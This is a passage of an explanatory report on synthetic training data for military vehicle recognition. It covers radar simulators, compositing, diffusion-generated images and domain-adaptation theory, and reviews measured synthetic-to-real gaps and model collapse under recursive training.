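Heslinga's panoramas combine real and artificial material. Compositing inserts artificial objects into real recordings, so only the objects need to be simulated. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) did this for radar in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*. They started with simulated vehicle echoes from MOCEM, a mask for each vehicle showing where it blocks the radar, and real MSTAR recordings of landscapes without target vehicles.

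For every training image, their program chooses a background and one to three vehicles. It cuts the vehicles' shadows out of the background, adds noise, blurs the edges as the real radar would, and then adds the vehicles' echoes. It draws a box around each vehicle based on where it inserted the vehicle. Some vehicles are on top of buildings or forests, which the researchers allowed because they believed odd positions would make the model more robust.

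A vehicle pasted into a radar image lacks the radar reflections between it and the ground in that image. Pasting may also leave traces that a detector could learn to find instead of vehicles. To test for this, Camus and colleagues inserted simulated trees and houses, which a detector relying on traces would also mark as targets. They also joined small real images into patchworks, in which every vehicle was still on its original ground. They concluded that their data had no such bias.

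The patchwork results are less clear. Camus and colleagues measured average precision, which reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms. Their Faster-RCNN detector improved from 89% on real vehicles pasted into new backgrounds to 98% on the patchworks. But their RetinaNet detector fell from 91% to 85%, even though the patchworks contained no trees or buildings that could cause errors. Joining the images may have caused the drop, but the test doesn't rule out that RetinaNet relied partly on traces of pasting.

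Compositing is most useful where background recordings are plentiful and targets are scarce, as in sonar, where most recordings of the seabed contain no threat. Heslinga and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 echoes of two dummy munitions, varying orientation, burial depth and sediment type, and injected them into real sonar data.

### Generative models

A generative model learns from examples what images tend to look like and then produces new ones, so it can work without a 3D model. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews three uses: generating a complete image, inserting an object into an existing photograph (inpainting), and translating one kind of image into another, such as a colour photograph into a thermal image.

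Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, used one called FLUX to make images of 15 types of military vehicle. Training a model of this kind involves mixing a compressed version of an image, x, with random noise, ε, in varying proportions:

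xₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

At t = 0 this is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. From the mixture, the value of t and a caption c, the model learns to predict the difference ε − x. Call its prediction v. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in small steps of size Δ:

xₜ₋Δ = xₜ − Δ · v(xₜ, t, c)

Different starting noise produces a different picture for the same caption. The calculation uses only learned associations between captions and images, with no description of a tank's shape comparable to a 3D model.

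FLUX's original training data included too few military vehicles for it to draw particular types reliably. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate version for each type on 8 or 24 real photographs. Another AI model described the photographs, and the language model GPT-4 wrote new captions to vary the scenes. Each version then generated 150 images. The researchers labelled each image with the vehicle type its version had been fine-tuned to draw. To get the bounding box, they ran a separate detector with the prompt "military vehicle" and kept only its top result.

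No step in this process checks that an image labelled "T90" really shows a T-90 tank. The image may show a different tank's turret and still carry that label. The researchers looked at the images and found that the boxes fitted the vehicles well, but this checks only the vehicles' location, not their type. If an image contained two vehicles and only one had a box, the detector would learn to treat the other as background.

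In another experiment, the researchers used an add-on called ControlNet to give FLUX an outline from a rendered 3D model, and reused the exact bounding box from the rendering as the label. The outline fixes most of the vehicle's shape and pose, but FLUX still invents the surface. Translation between image types has a similar weakness, because the original label stays correct only if the model leaves the object unchanged. Generators for medical scans have added or removed tumours.

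Learned world simulators, also called world models, take recent video frames and an action, such as a turn of the steering wheel, and generate the frames that might follow. In March 2025 the British self-driving company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching views for several car cameras. Users can specify the car's movement, the positions of other road users and the weather. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced its own world model in February 2026, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo says the model produces camera and laser-ranging data and can simulate events that its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado.

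These are the companies' own accounts. A generated video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong, for example by letting a car on ice stop too soon, because the model learned how cars usually move from recordings and is not constrained by an equation for friction. SOCOM told bidders it was open to both game-engine interfaces and tools that generate data from prompts, so its data may contain the errors of either method.

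### Written cases and text

People can also write invented training examples. The best-known case is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the health publication STAT that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had helped train the program on hypothetical patients, known as synthetic cases, including 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. In one example, the program recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. The hospital said this came from testing and no real patient had received the advice.

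The label on a hypothetical patient is the treatment a doctor would choose. Developers therefore trained Watson on the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital, and the cases contained no evidence about which treatments kept people alive. A reasonable argument for inventing patients is that old records often show treatments doctors would no longer recommend. But someone who writes a few hundred cases will probably overlook some combinations of illnesses. The reporting doesn't establish that the hypothetical cases caused the bad recommendations, so Watson is better evidence of how developers made such data than of any harm the data did.

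Language models now write training examples in much larger numbers. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained the model Alpaca on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. The label is again the answer given in the example, but an expert may not have read it. If the model that generates the examples gets a drug dose wrong, it may repeat the mistake in many of them, so the errors won't cancel out. Repeatedly training models on generated text can damage them further. Some answers are easier to trust because a program can check them by redoing a sum or running code against tests.

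### Exact and presumed labels

Simulators produce exact labels because they start with the label. The user chooses a vehicle type y and other settings z, such as the viewing angle and the ground, and the program computes the image:

x = g(y, z)

A simulator renders each image from its label, so the label can't be wrong about the simulated scene unless the program has a bug. A generative model receives a caption c and draws an image from p(x | c), the distribution of images it has learned to associate with that caption. The caption then serves as the label, because the image is presumed to match it. If one in twenty of the model's T-72s looks like a T-62, about 5% of the T-72 labels are wrong, and nothing in the dataset marks which ones.

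Hofmeijer and colleagues mention a way to combine the two approaches. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, uses reference photographs to prompt the creation of scenes in Blender. The model helps determine what each scene contains, and Blender still supplies the exact labels.

Even an exact label can be unhelpful. If a program calculates bounding boxes from the 3D positions of objects, it may mark a tank that is completely hidden behind a wall, and a detector can't learn anything useful from that example. The label "T-72" also means only that the user loaded a file with that name. If the file contains a poor model of the tank, the labels will be consistent, but every image will show a vehicle that differs from the real T-72.

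### What a generator can add

None of these methods can find out what an unfamiliar missile launcher looks like. Let W stand for the relevant facts about the world, D for the data behind a generator, A for the assumptions built into it and S for its output. If the facts can influence the output only through the data and the assumptions, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D, A)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Cover and Thomas prove in their textbook *Elements of Information Theory*. A generator can produce a million images, but together they contain no more information about the world than its data and assumptions did.

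Camus and colleagues had earlier tried to use a generative model to make simulated radar images look more like measured ones. The results were promising for vehicle types in the model's training data, but it couldn't refine images of types that were absent from that data.

Synthetic data can still be useful despite the inequality, because the assumptions used to make them can contain a great deal of knowledge. Salsa's assumptions include approximations to the laws of electromagnetism, which physicists established by experiment, and the 3D model adds the shape of the vehicle. Together they can give accurate information about a tank's radar echo even if no radar has ever flown over that tank. FLUX likewise combines eight photographs of a vehicle with what it learned about dust, light and foliage from a vast number of other images. But if all eight photographs show the front, any back it generates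 will be a guess.

Synthetic data can also help by presenting existing information in a form that is easier to learn from. For example, Heslinga and colleagues note that simple alterations such as flipping and cropping an image typically add no information but make it harder for a model to memorise its training examples. Neither flipping nor simulation will reveal that a Russian crew has welded a metal shed onto its tank, so somebody has to see the shed first and add it to the 3D model.

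## How well models trained on synthetic data perform on real data

A model trained on simulated images of tanks usually does worse on real ones, a drop known as the synthetic-to-real gap. In the experiments described below, radar models trained only on simulated images scored from 20% to 95% on measured ones, depending on how closely the simulations matched the test images and how the researchers trained the models.

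### A ceiling on real error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large this gap can be. Their theorem applies to models that choose between two answers, such as "tank" and "not a tank". Let ε_S(h) be the share of synthetic images that a model h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) the share of real images it gets wrong. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

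Here d(S, T) is the divergence between the synthetic images S and the real images T. Any two models of the same kind as h disagree at some rate on the synthetic images and at some rate on the real ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates across all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model of this kind can achieve, adding its error on synthetic images to its error on real ones.

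Suppose h gets 2% of synthetic images wrong, half the divergence is 20% and λ is 5%. Then its error on real images is at most 2% + 20% + 5% = 27%.

These numbers can illustrate the proof. Suppose the best joint model is wrong on 2% of synthetic images and 3% of real ones, which add up to the 5%. Since h is also wrong on 2% of synthetic images, the two models disagree on at most 4% of them. Their disagreement rate can be up to 20 percentage points higher on real images, or 24%. The joint model is wrong on 3% of real images, so h is wrong on at most 27%. Each step assumes the worst case, so 27% is an upper limit rather than a prediction, and h might be wrong on only 4% of real images.

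Developers can estimate the divergence roughly without labels by training a classifier to tell synthetic images from real ones. If the classifier mistakes 40% of each kind for the other, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4, half of which is the 20% in the example. If the classifier makes no mistakes, half the divergence is 100% and the ceiling is useless. This method gives only a lower limit on the divergence in the formula, so the true ceiling may be higher.

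Measuring λ requires real labels, because λ includes the joint model's error on real images. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough real labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a model from other data. In their experiments, they assumed λ was negligible. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a similar term in later versions of the bound, and estimating that term also usually requires some labelled real data.

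*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that two real-world problems can be consistent with the same synthetic data and still require different answers. Suppose one army welds metal sheds only onto its T-72 tanks and another only onto its T-62s. A simulator that doesn't model the sheds produces identical training images for both armies, but the correct label for a tank covered by a shed depends on the army. No method that learns from those images alone can guarantee a low error for both armies, however many images the simulator produces.

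The full theorem also contains a correction for estimating the divergence from a limited sample. Ben-David and colleagues left this correction out of their calculations when they tested the theory on simple linear models that classify product reviews. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each of two product categories, the correction alone comes to about 970%. The bound helps to explain where errors on real data come from, but nobody could use it to certify a target-recognition model.

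### Radar models trained only on simulations

Models trained on simulated radar images achieved impressive early results on SAMPLE, a dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It pairs measured images of ten vehicles with simulated versions. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained models on the simulated images and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) argued in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models trained on Full Synthetic MOCEM data* that this test was far too easy. The laboratory had built its simulations from 3D models of the actual vehicles measured, and had refined them with notes and photographs from the measurement campaign. It had also shifted each measured image so that the vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the simulated one. Nobody could do this in the field, because choosing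 a simulated image of the same vehicle at the same angle requires already knowing what the vehicle is. The images also cover only 70° of the 360° of viewing directions.

To remove these advantages, Camus and colleagues used the MOCEM simulator with uncorrected 3D models from the internet. The bulldozer model was 30 cm too long and had its blade raised, although the real blade lay on the ground. One lorry model lacked the front winch, and a wooden log on an anti-aircraft vehicle had the radar properties of metal. The researchers simulated ten vehicles from all sides and tested on 3,203 measured MSTAR images, including unsimulated variants of two of the vehicles.

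The combination of techniques that had done best on SAMPLE, at 91% for single models, fell to 20%, where guessing would score 10%. The best of the ten methods scored 27%. Randomly moving the vehicle by up to five pixels during training raised the best result to 54%, so part of the problem was that the vehicles were no longer in the expected place. During training, all the methods had appeared to learn well from the synthetic images, with no sign that they would fail.

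A simulator worse than the one behind SAMPLE could have produced the same collapse, so Camus and colleagues kept the SAMPLE simulations and changed only the test. They undid the shifts and added measured images of other variants of two vehicles. The best result fell from 91% to 49%, or to 66% when training included random shifts. The high scores had evidently depended on a close match between the simulated and measured scenes, which a developer can't expect for an adversary's equipment.

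The researchers then combined randomised simulations with adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image to increase the model's error. The combination reached 75% on MSTAR. They later improved the simulated images, partly by placing echoes more precisely within each pixel, and added the ray tracer Salsa.

| Simulated training images | Measured test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
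| SAMPLE, best earlier method | SAMPLE, aligned with the simulations | 91% |
| SAMPLE, best earlier method with random shifts | SAMPLE, not aligned, more vehicle variants | 66% |
| MOCEM, best earlier method with random shifts | MSTAR | 54% |
| MOCEM, randomised, with adversarial training | MSTAR | 75% |
| MOCEM, with more precise echoes | MSTAR | 80.6% |
| Salsa | MSTAR | 86.4% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together | MSTAR | 87.9% |
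| Salsa, with nine kinds of ground | MSTAR | 87% |

Camus and colleagues combined the two simulators, hoping that their errors would partly offset each other. The improvement over Salsa alone was small, at 1.6 percentage points, or about 50 more correct images out of 3,203, and the combined model also had more simulated images to learn from. The choice of simulator mattered more, since Salsa beat MOCEM by almost six points with the same 3D models and materials.

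The combined model's remaining errors are understandable. It recognised 76% of the T-72 images and mistook 20% for the similar T-62. If both count simply as main battle tanks, the score for that group is 92%. The confusion would matter much less to a commander who needs to know whether a tank is present than to an analyst who is trying to identify a unit by its equipment.

Models trained on real MSTAR images in the usual way score 95% or more, but their training and test images show the same individual vehicles in the same places. For a fairer comparison, Camus and colleagues trained an older type of model on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on others. Accuracy on the T-72 fell from 93% to 72%. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, it fell from 80% to 68%. Their models trained on simulations scored 77% on the T-72 and 80% on the BMP-2.

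This result is encouraging for synthetic data, but the comparison isn't quite even because the models trained on simulations used a newer architecture, adversarial training and averaging over ten networks, which might also have improved the models trained on real images. The result covers only two vehicles, but it shows that real training data can also have a serious gap if they come from the wrong individual vehicle.

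Most of this evidence comes from the simulators' own developers, who have used MSTAR repeatedly and so may have come to favour methods that happen to suit this test set. However, Camus and colleagues report similar results with different vehicles and a different radar, in a study where the team that trained the models had never seen the test data. They gave no figures for that study, and an outside group would need to repeat it before a buyer could rely on 88% as a general estimate.

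### Infrared and colour images

Synthetic images can also fill particular gaps in a real dataset. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) tested this with night-time infrared images of eight vehicle types, recorded for the US Army at distances of one to two kilometres. They trained a detector on real views of the front and back and tested it on views of the side. They then added side views to the training data, made in the Unity game engine from free 3D models.

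The synthetic views raised mean average precision (average precision averaged over the vehicle types) by 4.6%, to 94.6%. A predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. The detector must already have scored about 90% without any side views, so this gap was much milder than the one in the radar experiments. The real training and test images also came from the same collection, so the sensor and surroundings were similar.

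Mital and colleagues gained another 1.5% by editing the 3D models. They repeatedly hid random parts of an image and measured how the detector's answer changed, which let them map the parts of the vehicle it relied on. They then weakened or varied misleading features that two vehicle types shared, and made distinguishing features more prominent. Some of these edits made the synthetic images less realistic, so more realistic images are not always more useful. But the researchers made their maps from 50 test images, so the method needed real examples of the supposedly missing views, and the extra 1.5% may be slightly optimistic.

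Results for ordinary colour images can be far worse. Jeong and colleagues trained a detector on their 5,996 images from Unreal Engine and tested it on 174 real photographs from the web. Its mean average precision was 15.3%, compared with 80.4% for a detector trained on 600 real photographs. A detector trained and tested on the synthetic images alone scored 99.2%, which again shows that a high score on synthetic data doesn't guarantee a high score on real data.

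The 65-point difference probably overstates somewhat how much worse game-engine images are for training than real photographs. The researchers took each of the six categories of real photographs from a different online collection and used the same collections for training and testing. A detector trained on these photographs could therefore learn the typical style or background of the tank collection, much as radar models learned the ground under MSTAR vehicles. The detector trained on synthetic images couldn't learn these cues. This probably doesn't explain all 65 points.

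### Randomising the simulation

Developers can apply domain randomisation, which the Salsa study used for the ground, to anything else they can't predict. If the brightness of the ground varies across training images independently of vehicle type, the model can't use it to predict the label. The aim is to vary the simulated images so widely that real images fall within their range.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, express this by dividing an image's features into z_a, which are the same in simulated and real images, and z_s, which are specific to the simulation. Averaging over the second kind leaves only the first:

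P(z_a, y) = ∫ P(z_a, z_s, y) dz_s

where y is the vehicle type. In practice, the training program does the averaging by choosing new values of z_s at random. The formula assumes that someone can separate the two kinds of feature, which is the difficult part.

Kim and colleagues separate vehicles from the background by brightness, because vehicles usually return stronger radar echoes than the ground does. Their program describes the brightness values in each image with three bell curves. The two darker curves mostly represent ground and shadow, and the brightest one represents the vehicle. The program randomly changes the average of the darker curves by up to 60% and their spread by up to 40%. It leaves the brightest curve unchanged and adds noise to the whole image.

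On SAMPLE, this raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard network, from 52% to 95% on measured images after training only on simulated ones. Randomly changing the contrast and adding noise had already achieved 90%, so most of the gain didn't require the three curves. All eight networks improved, with final scores between 88% and 95%. But this was still the favourable test, which used near-copies of the measured scenes, and the experiments with MOCEM suggest that a harder test could produce much lower scores.

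Camus and colleagues measured what randomisation contributed in their MOCEM study by removing their techniques one at a time. With a ResNet18 and random shifts, accuracy was 26% when they fixed the strength of the ground's echo at a bad value and 43% at the best value they tried. Randomising the strength of this echo, the noise, the resolution and the vehicle's brightest points raised accuracy to 50%. Adversarial training then added 16 points, and a larger network added almost seven. Averaging over several models and several shifted copies of each test image added only about two.

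Randomisation did better than even a lucky guess, but it can only vary what the developer has thought of. The MOCEM models still recognised only 48% of images of the BRDM-2, a scout car, and randomising the ground would not correct a fault in the car's 3D model.

Camus and colleagues used nine kinds of ground in their Salsa experiments. They note that the real MSTAR vehicles apparently stood on the same field, so a test on real images can hardly show the benefit of varied ground, and they built a synthetic test to measure it. Models trained on one kind of ground lost 3.7 points on average when the ground changed, and models trained on all nine avoided most of that loss. The models trained on all nine averaged 93.6% accuracy on the synthetic test and 87% on real MSTAR images, even though the researchers had altered the synthetic test images to make them harder. A synthetic test can therefore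 help to compare training methods, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on real images.

### Adapting to real images

Another group of methods uses real images during training, although the images may have no labels. Feature adaptation follows directly from the divergence in the Ben-David bound. As *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains, one part of the model turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from these features whether the image is synthetic or real. The first part learns to classify the synthetic images while making the discriminator fail:

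minimise L_class − μ · L_domain

L_class is the classification loss on labelled synthetic images, L_domain is the discriminator's loss, and μ sets the balance between them. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the features no longer indicate whether an image is real or synthetic, so a classifier that works on synthetic features is more likely to work on real ones.

Without real labels, however, nothing ensures that real tanks end up with the same features as synthetic tanks. Suppose the synthetic images contain mostly tanks and the real ones mostly lorries. Matching the features of the two sets then pushes some real lorries towards the synthetic tanks. In the bound, the divergence shrinks and λ grows, but the developer sees only the change in divergence.

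Jeong and colleagues tried four adaptation methods that used unlabelled real photographs. The adapted detectors scored between 10.6% and 13.8%, below the 15.3% of the detector without adaptation. They correctly detected almost no soldiers, who made up 48% of the labelled objects in the real training photographs but 20% in the synthetic images. This mismatch may have contributed to the low scores. The comparison was also unfair to adaptation, because the researchers started the four adapted detectors from random weights and gave the unadapted one a network already trained on a large photograph collection.

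A small amount of labelling helped much more. When Jeong and colleagues gave a detector labels for which categories appeared in each real photograph, but not where, it reached 73.3%. Labelling a photograph "tank" is much faster than drawing a precise box around every tank in it, so this may be the easiest improvement for a developer with a few hundred real photographs.

Researchers can also train a generative model to make simulated images look like measured ones. Two groups reached almost 95% on radar images this way, but the method needs real measurements and, as described earlier, failed on vehicle types missing from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions a more cautious approach, in which an algorithm takes labelled synthetic data and unlabelled real data and must either return a model with low error or reject the real data. Rejection would often be the better outcome for a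 weapon or a medical device.

Fine-tuning is a simpler method, in which a developer trains a model on synthetic images and then on labelled real ones to correct errors it learned from the simulation. Jeong and colleagues did this with their 600 real photographs and reached 80.1%, almost the same as the 80.4% from real photographs alone. On a stricter measure, which also rewards boxes that fit closely, fine-tuning scored 51.5%, compared with 46.2% for real photographs alone. Synthetic training apparently did little to help the detector recognise which objects were present but helped it locate them more precisely, perhaps because the game engine's boxes are exact.

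The benefit on the stricter measure was uneven. The score for helicopters rose from 67.0% to 80.5% and the score for soldiers from 18.4% to 29.1%, while the score for artillery fell from 45.7% to 41.3%. Artillery also had the fewest synthetic examples, which fits the idea that better coverage helps. But the real test data contained only 28 pieces of artillery, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

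### Real images as an alternative

A generative model can't add information beyond its own data and assumptions, so developers should check whether suitable real images already exist before using one. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng et al., 2024) compared image classifiers fine-tuned on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with classifiers fine-tuned on real pictures retrieved from LAION-2B, Stable Diffusion's own training data.

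Training on the generated pictures helped with some tasks, but training on the retrieved ones worked as well or better every time. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the generated pictures' visual flaws and to mistakes in the details that distinguish one class from another. Such mistakes matter for military vehicles because a T-72 and a T-62 differ mainly in these details.

Retrieval works only if someone has photographed the object and the developer can find the picture. A physics simulator can produce radar images of a vehicle that no radar has measured, but retrieval can't. The study is therefore strong evidence against generating pictures of common objects, but it provides little evidence about simulating rare ones.

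Self-supervised learning uses unlabelled real images. In one common version, masked image modelling, the training program hides part of each image and the model learns to fill it in, with the hidden part serving as the answer. To do this well, the model has to learn how edges, surfaces and shadows usually fit together. A developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller labelled set. In 2021, Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook showed that this works well on photographs even with 75% of each image hidden.

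This method suits armed forces that have plenty of footage but few labels. Real footage also contains the actual sensor's noise and glare, which a simulator has to imitate. But the method can't teach a model the names of vehicles, and the model learns little about objects that don't appear in the footage. Shaya's pretrained radar model also showed that a large amount of real data doesn't guarantee success in a new place.

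### How much synthetic data to use

When both kinds of labelled data are available, a developer has to decide how much each should count. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that minimises a weighted average of the two errors,

α · ε_T(h) + (1 − α) · ε_S(h)

where α is the weight on real data. A high α makes the model depend on a few real examples, whose peculiarities it may mistake for general rules. A low α makes it depend on synthetic examples, which are plentiful but differ systematically from real ones. Leaving out constants, the resulting ceiling on real error varies with α as

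f(α) = 2B · √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)A

Here β is the share of real examples in the training set. B measures the uncertainty from limited data and shrinks as the training set grows. A measures the total gap between real and synthetic data, and is the sum of λ, the sampling correction and half the divergence.

More synthetic data can reduce the first term but not A. Once the number of real examples reaches about C/A², where C measures the complexity of the model, the best choice is α = 1, which means ignoring the synthetic data. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with C = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values similar to those in their review experiments, which puts the threshold at about 3,130 real examples. Beyond that threshold, using even an infinite amount of synthetic data would make the ceiling worse.

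Synthetic data can help when the number of real examples is below the threshold. With 1,000 real examples and 10,000 synthetic ones, the formula gives an optimal α of about 0.27. Real examples make up 9% of the training set but receive 27% of the weight, so each one counts almost four times as much as a synthetic one. If a better simulator halved the gap A, the threshold would rise to about 12,500 real examples, so synthetic data would remain useful even with much more real data. The formula also predicts that a very small synthetic set can be worth ignoring, because it adds the gap but barely reduces the uncertainty.

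These numbers come from a ceiling on the error of simple models, and they don't transfer to a modern image network. The general pattern did hold when Ben-David and colleagues used reviews of books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics to help classify reviews of clothing. The value of α that minimised the ceiling also gave a low measured error, and once there were enough clothing reviews, training on those alone worked best.

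Developers can also mix real and synthetic material within one image, as in the radar composites described earlier. Camus and colleagues reported an average precision of about 90% for detectors trained on these composites, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least a quarter. They chose this threshold because minor errors change the overlap greatly when vehicles are small. At the usual threshold of one half, their two detectors scored 49% and 83%. Both detectors thus learned to find vehicles, but one often drew inaccurate boxes around them.

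The radar studies don't show how many synthetic images replace one real image, because they didn't vary the number of real training images. Jeong and colleagues' results allow a crude comparison. They had ten synthetic images for every real photograph, but the synthetic set still produced less than a fifth of the real set's score. If the remaining errors come from systematic differences between the game engine and the real world, no number of synthetic images would be enough. In the T-72 experiment, by contrast, models trained on simulations beat a model trained on real images of the wrong individual tank.

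Adding synthetic images helps while they still add variety. Camus and colleagues' MOCEM models improved from 64% to 79% on five vehicles seen from a limited range of angles when the training set grew from 386 to 2,215 images. The larger set included viewing angles that the smaller one had skipped. Adding images at angles that a set already covers densely would presumably help much less, and the same money might pay for a better 3D model or a few hundred real labels.

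## What happens when generated data train the next generator

A developer who trains an image generator on real photographs may later train a newer generator on the first one's pictures, either deliberately or because a dataset collected from the web includes them. Repeating this can lead to model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. A model loses information about rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse its output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variety.

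"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" identifies three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures. Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse.

### How rare cases disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the process with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, the chance of never rolling a 2 is about 16%. If that happens and someone weights a new die to match those ten rolls, the new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any later die made the same way.

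Now suppose one in 1,000 training images shows a rare missile launcher, and the generator learns this share exactly. The chance that 1,000 generated images include no launcher is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a round of generated images contains no launchers, the next generator has none to learn from, and the launcher can't reappear. If one or two remain, the next round may lose them, though the launcher's share can also rise by chance. The chance that the launcher has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. A vehicle that makes up 1% of the images has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, and one that makes up 10% has almost no chance of disappearing.

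If a dataset contains one image of each of the 36,000 combinations of vehicle, angle and background counted earlier, each combination is as likely to disappear as the launcher, and about half would be missing after two rounds. This estimate is pessimistic because a real generator can fill some gaps by combining features of similar images. But it can't do this for an unusual fracture or a new weapon that resembles nothing else in the data, and mistakes in those cases often do the most harm.

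### A normal distribution refitted 100 times

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a single measurement, such as a vehicle's length. Fit a normal distribution to 100 samples by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new samples from the fit, and repeat. The fitted mean m is the average of the samples, and the fitted variance is

s² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)²

Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so this estimate is slightly too low on average. From one generation to the next,

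E[s²ₜ₊₁ | s²ₜ] = (1 − 1/n) · s²ₜ

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. In a fit with exactly this variance and an unchanged mean, values at least three original standard deviations from the mean fall from one sample in 370 to one in 1.4 million, while values within one original standard deviation rise from 68% of samples to 90%.

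In most runs, the variance falls below its expected value, because a few high-variance runs pull up the average. The median variance after 100 generations is about 13% of the original. The fitted mean also drifts, typically by 0.8 times the original standard deviation.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the downward bias in the variance estimate. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one. This happens because random rises and falls multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original.

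### Replacing real data or adding to them

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model was then given each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and generated the next 64. The next model was trained on this generated text, which was the same size as the original dataset. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

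The average damage was less dramatic. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Perplexity on real text rose and then levelled off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined a graph in an earlier version of the paper and put the plateau at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

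Finite samples probably don't explain all of the damage, because OPT-125m generated its text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to drop unusual wording.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that developers discard their old data. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Error on held-out stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. The larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of entirely new stories still got worse, though more slowly.

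They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples generated per round and σ² the variance of the noise in the answers. After n rounds, the error is

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

adding: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round i make up 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise shifts the model by only 1/i as much, and the corresponding term in the squared error is 1/i². If the developer discards the old data but generates i times as much in round i, the terms are roughly 1/i, and their sum grows slowly without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first round's error.

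| Round | Old data discarded, same amount generated | Old data discarded, growing amount generated | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

Rare cases can disappear even when the average error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated pictures of faces, and error still rose slowly even when they kept all the data. The later faces still varied in gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

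Keeping all the data also increases the compute needed for each round of training. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of using the data. One of them needs less compute because each generation trains on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, and it led to gradual degradation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can still do worse than one trained only on the real data, because synthetic examples come to dominate the training set.

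### Small synthetic shares and the meaning of "collapse"

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds much more alarming. In their regression setting, as little as one synthetic example in 1,000 can lead to collapse, by which they mean that ever larger training sets stop improving the model. In the simplest case, the extra error that remains with unlimited data is

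ζ = p² · c²

where p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data's rule for assigning answers differs from the real one. The model in effect learns a weighted average of the two rules. If half the data are synthetic, the remaining error is a quarter of what it would be with synthetic data alone. If one example in 1,000 is synthetic, it is a millionth. The limit on improvement therefore exists at any constant share, but in this simple model a very small share does very little harm.

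This result also doesn't require a loop. Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data as synthetic if their distribution differs from that of the real data, so the remaining error resembles the fixed gap A in Ben-David's analysis.

The kind of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of large-scale training and found that mixing model-rephrased text with natural text did not necessarily harm the trained model. Generated textbook-style text often made the model worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

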